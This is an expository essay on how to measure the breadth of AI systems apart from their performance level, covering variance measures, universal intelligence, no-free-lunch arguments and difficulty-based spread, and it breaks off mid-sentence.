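# Measuring how general an AI system is, apart from how well it performs

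## What it means to measure breadth apart from performance

The generality, or breadth, of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the range of tasks it can handle, as opposed to how well it handles any one of them. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. A current language model can translate, write code and answer questions about tax law, some of it well and some of it badly. Most evaluations reduce such results to an average score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test tasks. A system that does a little of everything can get the same average as one that does a few things superbly. Measures of generality are meant to quantify that difference.

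How generality is measured now carries some legal weight, because the European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The Act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. One of its recitals uses size as a stand-in for generality: a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, instead proposes testing models in four cognitive domains and merging the four scores into one figure for generality. Producing such a figure is much easier than making sure that it reflects breadth and not just a high level of performance.

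### Two agents with the same average

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small example. Two agents attempt six tasks. An agent is whatever takes the test, such as a person, an animal or a program. Each task has four items, which an agent either solves or fails. The results form a response matrix, a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task or item, and a score in each cell.

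Agents P and Q each attempt the same six tasks, with four items per task. P solves three items on each of three tasks and two on each of the others. Q solves all four items on three tasks, three on another, and none on the remaining two. Both solve 15 of the 24 items, a mean score of 0.625.

We can next compare the variance of each agent's task scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. It is 0.016 for P and 0.203 for Q. On this evidence P is the generalist, since it scores above zero on every task, while Q scores zero on two.

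Q consistently solves the easy items, but its success rate drops sharply as the items get harder. P solves some items and fails others at every level of difficulty, in about the same proportion. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues group the 24 items into four domains, P fails every item in one of them, including the easy ones. Q, by contrast, is broadly competent up to a certain difficulty.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
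|---|---|---|
| Scores on the six tasks | 0.75 three times, 0.5 three times | 1 three times, 0.75 once, 0 twice |
| Mean | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Variance across tasks | 0.016 | 0.203 |
| Variance across single items | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Success by difficulty | Patchy at every level | Solid on easy items, then a sharp fall |

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) illustrates the same intuition by comparing an ordinary pocket calculator, which fails on numbers too long for its display, with an imaginary one that multiplies only even numbers. The pocket calculator is still a general multiplier because its failures come from limited capacity, whereas the even-numbers calculator fails on problems no harder than those it gets right.

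### What the variance leaves out

Anyone who reads generality straight off the variance makes three assumptions, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object to each.

Measuring breadth from scores on different tasks assumes that the scores are comparable, so that 0.75 on one task means as much as 0.75 on another, but they rarely are. In video games, a common test bed for AI, 10,000 points may be a poor result in one game and 50 points a good one in another. Rescaling the scores helps, but someone has to choose the scale.

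The variance also depends on how the items are grouped. The figure of 0.016 is calculated with the six tasks as the units. If the same 24 items are grouped by domain instead, P scores zero in one domain. If the four domains were equal in size, the variance of P's domain scores would be at least 0.13, more than eight times the earlier figure, even though P's answers are the same. Calculating the variance over individual items does not solve the problem. When items have only two outcomes, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share solved, so it depends only on the mean and is the same for P and Q.

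The most damaging assumption is that the tasks are equally hard. Q's two zeros look like specialisation only if the reader does not know that the items Q failed are difficult. This problem is easy to miss because test designers usually remove very easy and very hard questions, on which everybody gets the same result and which therefore do not help to rank test-takers. The remaining questions cover a narrow range of difficulty, so the difference between failing at hard tasks and failing at certain kinds of task may never appear.

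So the reversal in favour of Q depends on a difficulty function, a rule that gives each item a number for how hard it is. If Q's two failed tasks were labelled easy instead, Q would be a specialist again. Some difficulty functions are intrinsic, based on properties of the item itself, such as its size, the number of its components, the noise in an image, or the working memory a solution needs. Others are extrinsic, based on the results of other agents, so that an easy item is one that most of them solve. An item's extrinsic difficulty can therefore change when the pool of agents changes.

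The European study mixes the two kinds. Burden and colleagues recommend having a language model use written rubrics to grade how much of a given ability each question demands. They would then calibrate the grades on people, so that about one person in 1,000 succeeds at level 3. They acknowledge that the top of such a scale is less reliable. Naively confirming that one person in 100,000 can solve a question would take roughly 100,000 test-takers, so the highest levels would have to rely on extrapolation or hand-picked experts.

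### Three readings of generality

Writers on the subject use "general" in at least three senses, and different observations count for each.

A system is general across difficulty if it solves nearly all items up to some level of difficulty and few beyond it. The evidence for this is a success rate that stays high and then falls steeply as items get harder. Failures on items easier than those the system solves count against it. Q is more general than P in this sense. Measuring this kind of generality requires a difficulty function but no list of domains.

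*Across domains.* The evaluator lists fields, such as language, arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and looks at the system's score in each. An acceptable score in all or most fields is evidence of generality, and a score far below the rest is evidence against it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reproduces a scale by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that works this way. Its upper levels run from mastery of several domains, through mastery of the majority of human cognitive domains, to a "fully general AI system" that can handle all of them. The result depends heavily on which fields are listed. Burden and colleagues cut their list from 14 cognitive abilities to four domains to reduce the testing developers had to do, so a model that is weak in one of the discarded abilities might look more even than it is.

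In the third sense, a system is general if it copes with task families none of whose tasks appeared in its training. A task family is a group of tasks that share rules or format but differ in their instances. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formally defines a family as tasks that share an interface, meaning what the system can observe and do, and structural limits such as a bounded length. It also ties every notion of generality to a stated probability distribution over the tasks. Success on a held-out family counts as evidence of generality, while a high score on familiar families followed by a collapse on new ones counts against it, however many familiar families there were.

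Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, sets a stricter condition, that the tasks be new to the developers too, because a developer who knows the test can work out how to solve it and write the solution into the program. In the 1960s, for example, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but in Chollet's view its programmer had solved them. He discounts benchmarks made up of many published tasks for the same reason. Developers can prepare for all of the tasks, so he argues that adding more of them tests a wider range of skills but still doesn't test adaptability.

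A system can be general in one sense and narrow in another. A pocket calculator is general across levels of difficulty in multiplication, but not across domains. A system trained on past exam papers in 50 subjects may perform evenly across domains and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of question. Q would again be the uneven one if the six tasks were treated as six domains. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for the ability to take on entirely new tasks across the whole range of human experience. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues apply it to the distribution of success over difficulty. Their experiments cover skills that the agents already have, although they hold that the same measures would suit tests of learning. Because definitions differ, two papers can reach opposite conclusions about whether a system is general and both be correct.

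### Neither generalisation nor the *g* factor

Generality is different from generalisation, which in the standard statistical sense means accurate prediction on data that a model did not see in training. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the classical theory assumes the training data and the new data are drawn independently from the same distribution. When the new data come from a different distribution, the theory covers little and offers no guarantees in the general case.

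A program that sorts unfamiliar photographs into cats and dogs generalises well but is extremely narrow. Conversely, Chollet describes a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game. It handles all board positions without generalising to any of them, because nothing in the game could be new to it. A system can likewise be broad simply because it covers many tasks. Generalisation and generality overlap only in the third reading of generality, where a system has to apply what it learned to a whole new family of tasks. Even there, generality refers to how far the process of generalisation reaches.

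Psychologists can estimate where a person stands on the *g* factor, or general intelligence, but the estimate is a level of ability, not a score for how evenly that ability extends across tasks. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others, and he inferred *g* as the factor underlying those correlations. The strength of *g* therefore describes a particular population on a particular set of tests. It cannot be calculated from one person's results, which contain no correlation between tests.

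### A test for a separate measure

A measure of generality counts as distinct from a measure of performance if it does two things. It must distinguish a weak generalist, which can do the easy tasks of every kind, from a strong specialist, which can do even hard tasks, but only of one kind. It must also stay the same when a system improves uniformly across all kinds of task, because only the system's level of performance has changed.

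Raw variance fails on both counts. P and Q show the first failure, and *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) gives an example of the second. One agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks, and another scores exactly twice as much on each: 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second agent's variance is four times as large, so the better agent looks less general. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes this difference. But if the second agent had instead scored three points more on every task, giving 6, 6, 5 and 6, the variance would stay the same and this ratio would fall by about half. What "uniformly better" means therefore depends on the scale of the scores. In a measure based on difficulty, it means that the agent's whole pattern of success shifts towards harder items.

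Counting the tasks on which a system reaches some pass mark also fails to separate breadth from performance, because the count rises when every score rises. The ranking depends on the pass mark too. At 0.5, P passes all six tasks and Q passes four, but at 0.75, P passes three and Q still passes four. Any definition of breadth that includes a minimum standard of performance is likely to have a similar problem, so the Levels of AGI grid needs checking as well, even though it grades performance and generality on separate axes.

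Some definitions of generality do not separate breadth from performance. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This is an average, and it is the same for P and Q. A few paragraphs later they rightly argue that a rule depending only on the mean gives equal scores to a model that fails trivial tasks and a model that fails only the hardest, and they look instead at how success varies with difficulty. The merged domain score that Burden and colleagues propose also mixes breadth with performance, because it goes up when a model improves equally in every domain. This may be acceptable for the AI Act, where competence and breadth both matter, but it makes the score a poor measure of breadth alone.

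The difficulty-based approach looks more promising, at least in the ideal case. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo imagine one agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and useless beyond it, and another that is perfect up to difficulty 2 and useless beyond that. Their measure gives both agents maximum generality. The two differ only in capability, with the stronger agent solving everything the weaker one solves. Real agents' results are less regular, and whether the measure still separates generality from capability for them is an empirical question.

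Even a measure that passed the test would not show how good an agent is. Hernández-Orallo starts from the idea that a general agent has similar success on a wide range of tasks, and he accepts that an agent that is "calamitous" at all of them is therefore completely general. Without a performance level beside it, a high generality score could belong to an agent that fails at everything.

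## Definitions over all possible tasks

An evaluator who measures breadth across domains has to choose which domains to list, and the verdict depends on that choice. Some theorists have tried to avoid this choice by including every possible task. In the best-known attempt, *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) surveyed expert definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula, which measures generality as breadth across every domain a computer could simulate.

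### Universal intelligence

The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

π is the agent and μ is an environment. On each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Almost any task fits this scheme, including chess if a win brings a reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so no single environment can dominate the sum. E contains all such environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The value of the sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

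The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter give two reasons for unequal weights. First, E is infinite, and equal weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Second, they appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that guess as people do here.

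The first reason is hard to dispute, but any set of weights with a finite total would satisfy it. The choice of simplicity rests on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that step but supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a few agents. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight and the program earns little reward anywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to which rewards scores higher, because most environments have some regularity it can exploit. The measure therefore favours breadth, but because it is a weighted sum, very different agents can get the same score. Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earns the full reward in the simplest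 one and nothing in the others scores 0.5, as does an agent that earns 4/7 of the reward in all three. And if an agent improves evenly everywhere, its score rises although its breadth has not changed. Universal intelligence combines breadth and performance level in one number, which suits Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale of intelligence but can't serve as a measure of generality alone.

### The choice of reference machine

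The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or formally on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines changes every K(μ) by at most the length of a translator, a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter count this limit as some protection but admit that the order of two agents can still change. The protection looks weak, since a 20-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million.

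*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of weights can distort the score. It is the most damaging critique of the measure, which Hutter also co-wrote. The construction starts from an environment in which the agent's first action determines all later reward. One action leads to "heaven", with full reward forever, and the other to "hell", with no reward ever again. This environment gets 99.9 per cent of the total weight, and the remaining 0.1 per cent is shared among all environments in the old proportions. Every environment still has some weight, which is all that the formal definition of a universal weighting requires. Yet an agent whose first action happens to lead to heaven now scores above 0.999, and one whose first action leads to hell scores below 0.001, whatever either of them can do in the other environments.

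This trick works against any agent, because whoever sets the weights can look up the agent's first move and favor tasks where that move leads to the lowest possible reward from then on. It works even against AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to get the highest possible score when it and the test use the same reference machine. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it. Conversely, Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some weighting brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

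These proofs show that bad machines exist, not that a sensible choice gives silly rankings, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural machine is. One proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some trusted machine, but then somebody has to choose the trusted machine. Requiring short translators also may not exclude every rigged machine. Leike and Hutter describe a rigged weighting that makes AIXI follow a prescribed course of action to avoid hell, unless its expected reward on that course falls below a chosen threshold. With the threshold at a thousandth of the maximum reward, the translator that runs the trusted machine's programs on the rigged one needs only about 10 bits. The length of the opposite translator depends partly on how complicated the prescribed course is, so a machine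 rigged in favour of something simple might pass the test.

An evaluator who includes every task therefore still has to choose how to weight them, and that choice is harder to see than a choice of which tasks to include.

### An approximation that runs

Universal intelligence also can't be calculated. No procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, because none can tell in general whether a program will ever stop. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out that the same formula also works for a narrower set of environments, and suggest a version that counts running time as well as program length.

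*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) defines an agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) as its average reward over randomly sampled environments. Each environment is a program generated by drawing random bits until the program is complete. The probability of drawing a particular program halves with each additional bit, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. This avoids having to compute each environment's Kolmogorov complexity, but the true complexity of any given environment remains unknown.

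They chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction that produces random values. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

The agents were all simple by current standards. One, called Freq, ignored its observations and chose the action with the best average reward. Three used variants of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 turns, the scores rose in the order Legg and Veness had expected, from the random agent through Freq and the Q-learners to MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI ranked lower in shorter episodes, apparently because its complex world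 model takes longer to learn. Changing the number of symbols on the tape, or the order in which the program delivered observations and rewards, made no qualitative difference.

This is somewhat encouraging, but all the variations were small changes to one reference machine, whereas the worry is about using different machines. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tested only one. Agreement with the expected order is also weak evidence when the expectation comes from the people who built the test. The sample of environments was peculiar too. Almost 40 per cent came from programs of ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found the shortest ones dull, and many of those with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them. A high AIQ shows that an agent can learn the regularities of small random programs, but it is unclear how well it predicts performance on tasks such as translation or tax law.

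### No free lunch

Giving every task the same weight, which may seem fairer, is possible only if the set of tasks is finite. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem for search, where an algorithm examines the possible solutions to a problem one at a time and looks for good ones. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, any two search algorithms that never examine the same solution twice perform identically.

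For example, a searcher may open two of three boxes. Each box is either empty or holds a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. Searcher A always opens the left box and then the middle one. Searcher B opens the middle box first, and then the left box if the middle one held a prize or the right box if it was empty.

| Prizes found in two openings | Searcher A | Searcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 arrangements | 2 arrangements |
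| One | 4 arrangements | 4 arrangements |
| None | 2 arrangements | 2 arrangements |
| Average | 1 prize | 1 prize |

B's cleverness doesn't improve its results, because when all eight arrangements count equally, an unopened box holds a prize half the time, whatever the opened boxes contained. Both searchers have the same distribution of results, not just the same average. So when all possible tasks count equally, a measure of generality based on variance across tasks can't distinguish two searchers with fixed rules any better than the mean can.

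If the left box is always empty, four arrangements remain. A then finds 0.5 prizes on average, B finds 0.75, and a searcher that opens the middle and right boxes finds 1. This ranking comes entirely from the structure of the task universe. Unequal weights produce a ranking only if they favour a pattern that a searcher can exploit. For example, if exactly one box holds a prize and each box is equally likely to be the one, the arrangements with no prize, two or three have zero weight, yet A and B tie again, at an average of two thirds of a prize.

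So a claim that one system is more general than another needs a structured task universe, and it holds only for that universe. The theorem still allows broad competence, because one searcher can beat another on every task that people care about, provided it does worse on tasks that nobody will ever meet. It doesn't favour specialists either, because their gains on their own tasks are cancelled out elsewhere, just as a generalist's are. Some critics have used the theorem against universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that it doesn't apply, since their weights are not uniform, but this also means that their measure depends heavily on the choice of weights.

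### Choosing difficulty first

José Hernández-Orallo proposes a different way to fill the task universe, in which the evaluator first decides how much each level of difficulty should count and then chooses tasks at each level. His work with colleagues on agents P and Q also relied on the difficulty of each item.

An environment's complexity differs from its difficulty, because complex environments can be easy. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intricate world that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Describing this world takes a long program, but an agent that does nothing succeeds in it. They consider a task difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to an agent's model of the world, not to its plan for getting rewards.

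The two schemes distribute weight very differently across levels. Suppose there is one task at each level from 1 to 20. If each task has half the weight of the one before, the first ten levels hold 99.9 per cent of the total, and an agent's performance above level 10 hardly affects its score. If all levels have equal weight, the upper ten hold half the total, which gives an evaluator much more information about where the agent begins to fail.

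Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built an early test around graded complexity in 1998. In their C-test, the test-taker fills in missing letters in sequences, as in many IQ tests, but each item has a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has complexity 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves two series and continues with g, has complexity 12. The calculation uses Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which takes account of running time and is therefore computable. It still takes a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, working out the complexity of a 15-symbol program took more than 2 trillion program runs. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado also kept only items for which one explanation is much simpler than its rivals, which makes the answers less sensitive to the reference machine.

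Legg and Hutter object that the C-test is passive. The test-taker predicts letters and never has to explore or act, so a system that can only predict could pass. This is a fair criticism of the C-test but not of choosing difficulty first, which would work equally well with interactive tasks. Any such scheme still requires someone to decide where the difficulty scale begins and ends and which tasks represent each level. If all the tasks at level 12 are letter sequences, an agent can look competent at that level but fail at every other kind of task of the same difficulty, so the mix of domains has to be settled separately.

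### Are humans general?

In late 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence, even in humans, who are usually treated as the standard example of it. He said the term really just means human-level intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

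LeCun makes his case at greater length in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Like Legg and Hutter, he and his colleagues define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. They take Hassabis to mean something weaker by general intelligence, the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time, memory and data. They think humans have neither ability.

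Their first argument is that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, only seems good at chess because other people are so bad at it. Ordinary computers beat him easily, and writing a program that does so is no longer hard. This is a weak argument against human generality because it concerns the level of human performance, not its breadth. Chess also offers an argument for human generality. Legg and Hutter observe that if somebody changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

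The better argument is about the number of possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that they feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. The arithmetic supports the first claim. There are 2^1024 ways to assign yes or no to every string of ten binary digits, a number with 309 digits, and no brain could tell more than a negligible fraction of them apart. But the same holds for every physical device, so the argument can't show that humans are narrower than anything else. It also counts all those assignments equally, though nearly all of them are patternless lists that nobody could do better than memorise. The no-free-lunch theorem uses the same equal weighting, under which no system is more general than another. LeCun is right that humans aren't general under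 that weighting, but it is a poor basis for judging whether they are general.

Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hassabis considers the brain general in the sense of a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. This standard is easy to meet. The programming language BF meets it with eight symbols, and a BF interpreter does nothing useful until somebody writes it a program. Hassabis makes the stronger claim that brains can *learn* anything computable, but his distinction between general and universal intelligence doesn't establish this. No experiment could refute the claim either, because it allows unlimited time and data, so any failure might only mean that the learner needed longer.

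The limited evidence on humans in abstract task universes suggests that they don't perform especially well. Legg and Hutter suspected that a person might score no higher on universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness mention experiments by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in small artificial environments of three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' random structure suited the algorithm. If so, the result supports a modest version of LeCun's claim, that human breadth is limited to the kinds of structure found in the human world. Hassabis could accept that and still call this range very broad. He and LeCun disagree mainly about which tasks the word "general" should cover, and less about what people can do.

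### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the word "general". They propose that the field aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills. Chollet's approach also centres on learning, but they reject its human-centred scope.

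To justify the change, they argue that a definition of the field's goal should be feasible, internally consistent and open to assessment, and that most existing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) fail at least one of these conditions. In their view, definitions that refer to human abilities or economically valuable work are inconsistent because a subset of tasks isn't general, and universal intelligence is infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. The second objection is misplaced, because Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence as a scale on which any agent has a position, even a random one, and such a scale is feasible even if no agent can reach the top.

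Their case for specialisation also relies on the no free lunch theorem, but goes beyond what the theorem shows. They restate it as the claim that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will outperform it. That is a separate argument, and it assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. Yet they note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that a theorem about the average over all problems can't settle.

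They have a stronger example in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, which succeeded because it was designed around one scientific problem. They expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will do worse than a specialist at each, unless it contains specialised parts and a way of routing each request to the right one. This exception matters for measurement because a test of behaviour would score a collection of specialists behind a good router as a broad system. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of answers. So the claim that specialisation wins, if true, is about how to build capable systems and leaves open how broad they can be.

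Like the definitions it is meant to replace, SAI lacks a fully specified set of tasks and weights for them. Learning speed can be timed on any one task, but an overall speed requires both. An average speed would also hide unevenness across tasks, as an average score does. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which they leave undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. But it would affect the scores. A system that quickly picks up bookkeeping but is slow to learn how to comfort a child would probably rank higher by market price than by a public vote.

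## Generality as the shape of success across difficulty

Task difficulty can also be used to measure generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sort an agent's results by difficulty and calculate generality from the shape of the pattern.

### From results to a curve

A difficulty function gives each task a number *h*, and ψ(*h*) is the agent's average success, from 0 to 1, on tasks of difficulty *h*. The plot of ψ(*h*) against *h* is the agent characteristic curve.

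Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Success is a proportion and has no units, so the area has the same units as difficulty. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. Its average score depends on the mix of tasks. If 80 of a test's 100 tasks have difficulty 5 or less, the agent scores 0.8, and adding more easy tasks would raise that score without changing the capability.

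The slope of the curve might seem the natural measure of generality, since a general agent's success should fall steeply. But real curves often zigzag. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show one for a letter-series program that is too jagged to have a meaningful slope. They work instead with the first moment of the curve, in which each success counts in proportion to its difficulty:

*M* = ∫ *h* · ψ(*h*) d*h*

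Dividing *M* by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. If the curve is a clean step, with full success up to Ψ and none beyond, that average is Ψ/2 and *M* is Ψ²/2. No other curve with the same area has a smaller *M*, because a step packs all the success into the easiest levels. Spread measures how far an agent's curve exceeds this minimum:

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Spread, *S*, is 0 for a clean step and grows as success moves from easy tasks to hard ones. Its square root expresses it in units of difficulty. Generality is the reciprocal of spread, 1/*S*, which is infinite for a clean step.

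The formula first appeared in *I.G*, a working report by Hernández-Orallo (2018). The report also interprets the spread as the standard deviation when success falls off along a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. An agent with capability 5 and spread 1 would then solve about 84 per cent of tasks at difficulty 4, half at difficulty 5 and 16 per cent at difficulty 6.

### Four agents

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and four agents take the test.

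| Agent | Solves | Capability | *M* | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| C | Everything up to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Only tasks above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

A, B and D have the same capability, and they would also have the same average score on a test with equally many tasks at each level, but they differ in spread. A and C have the same spread, although A is much more capable. At least on these idealised curves, then, spread can vary independently of capability, as a separate measure of generality should.

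The last column makes results from different tests easier to compare. A spread of 5 means one thing on a scale that ends at 10 and another on a scale that ends at 1,000. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore compare the agent with two reference curves of the same capability on a scale from 0 to *q*. A flat curve, where success is unrelated to difficulty, has a squared spread of Ψ(*q* − Ψ). A reversed step, with success only on the hardest tasks, has twice that. Normalised generality runs from −1 at the reversed step through 0 at the flat curve to +1 at the clean step:

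normalised generality = 1 − *S*² / (Ψ(*q* − Ψ))

For D this gives 1 − 50/25 = −1.

The published equation contains an extra square root, which must be a mistake because it would require the root of a negative number for every agent that does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, including A and C. The formula above drops the root. Another fix is to take the root of the absolute value and then restore the sign. The two fixes agree at −1, 0 and +1 but differ in between. For example, a value of 0.25 under the first is 0.5 under the second.

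Neither repair works for an agent that solves nothing or everything. Both kinds of agent have a spread of 0 and therefore infinite generality, and the normalised formula divides zero by zero.

### What follows from the formula

To separate breadth from level, the spread must above all stay the same when an agent's whole curve shifts along the difficulty axis. Suppose an agent improves by *k* levels, so its curve slides to the right and it solves every task in the gap that opens on the left. Its capability rises by *k*, and *M* rises by *k*Ψ + *k*²/2. These changes cancel in 2*M* − Ψ², so the spread does not change.

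Normalised generality lacks this property. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 3, half the tasks from 3 to 5 and nothing harder has a spread of 1 and a normalised generality of 0.96. If it improves by five levels, its spread is still 1 but its normalised generality falls to 0.89, because its capability is now close to the top of the scale. The drop is small, but it makes a change in level look like a loss of breadth. The raw spread is therefore better for comparing agents on a single test.

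*Compactness* means that moving success from harder to easier tasks always increases generality if capability stays constant. Hernández-Orallo justifies this by the resources that harder tasks require. In one of his models, a solution of difficulty *h* takes *h* bits to store, and there are 2^*h* solutions at that difficulty. Storing all the solutions for levels 1 to 5 takes 258 bits, whereas storing those for levels 6 to 10 takes 18,176. Both sets add 5 to capability, so an agent with limited memory should start with the easy ones.

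The measure gives each level of difficulty the same weight, however many tasks it contains. Levels 1 to 5 contain 62 solutions and levels 6 to 10 contain 1,984. If each solution stands for one task, an agent like D solves 32 times as many different tasks as an agent like A, yet D gets the lowest possible generality and A the highest. Equal weighting is defensible, but this result is awkward because a general agent is ordinarily thought of as one that can do many things.

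Transitivity makes general agents predictable. If a perfectly general agent solves a task, it also solves every easier one, and of two such agents, the more capable solves everything the other does. Neither claim holds for ordinary agents, even when one agent's curve lies entirely above another's. If the weaker agent solves 30 per cent of the tasks at some difficulty and the stronger solves 60 per cent, the 30 per cent may include tasks that the stronger agent fails.

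### The variance version of 2018

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used a different formula in November 2018, eight months after *I.G*. They were working with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test-takers from the same results. In these models an item has a discrimination, which describes how sharply it separates able test-takers from weaker ones. They wanted an equivalent for agents and defined it as

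generality = 1 / Σ σ²(*h*)

where σ²(*h*) is the variance of the agent's scores among tasks of difficulty *h*, and the sum runs over all levels. The idea is attractive. If difficulty alone decides whether an agent succeeds, equally difficult tasks should have the same outcome. When the outcomes differ, something else about the tasks must matter, which suggests specialisation.

With ten levels of difficulty, A and C have no variance at any level, so their generality is infinite. B has a variance of 0.25 at each level, which adds up to 2.5 and gives a generality of 0.4. D fails every easy task and solves every hard one, so it has no variance at any level either, and its generality is also infinite. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe a general agent as "consistently good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones", but their formula measures only how consistent the agent is at each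 level, not whether it does better on easier problems.

The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the difficulty scale. With a single level, the formula reduces to the reciprocal of the plain variance. With 20 levels instead of ten, B's total doubles and its generality halves, although B itself has not changed. Very fine divisions leave too few tasks at each level for a stable variance, so Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo required at least ten tasks per level in their analysis. Spread avoids the problem with D because *M* depends on where the successes lie.

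### A restatement that changes the measure

Dhar and colleagues cite the 2021 measure as the basis for their own but changed the formula. Their larger aim is to replace talk of intelligence in AI evaluation with talk of generality. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that systems should handle many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that a real inner trait explains success (realism). They argue that evaluation needs only generality.

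Their first definition of generality is expected performance, but they soon move on to one based on the agent characteristic curve. The curve is the same as in the 2021 measure, but the spread is different:

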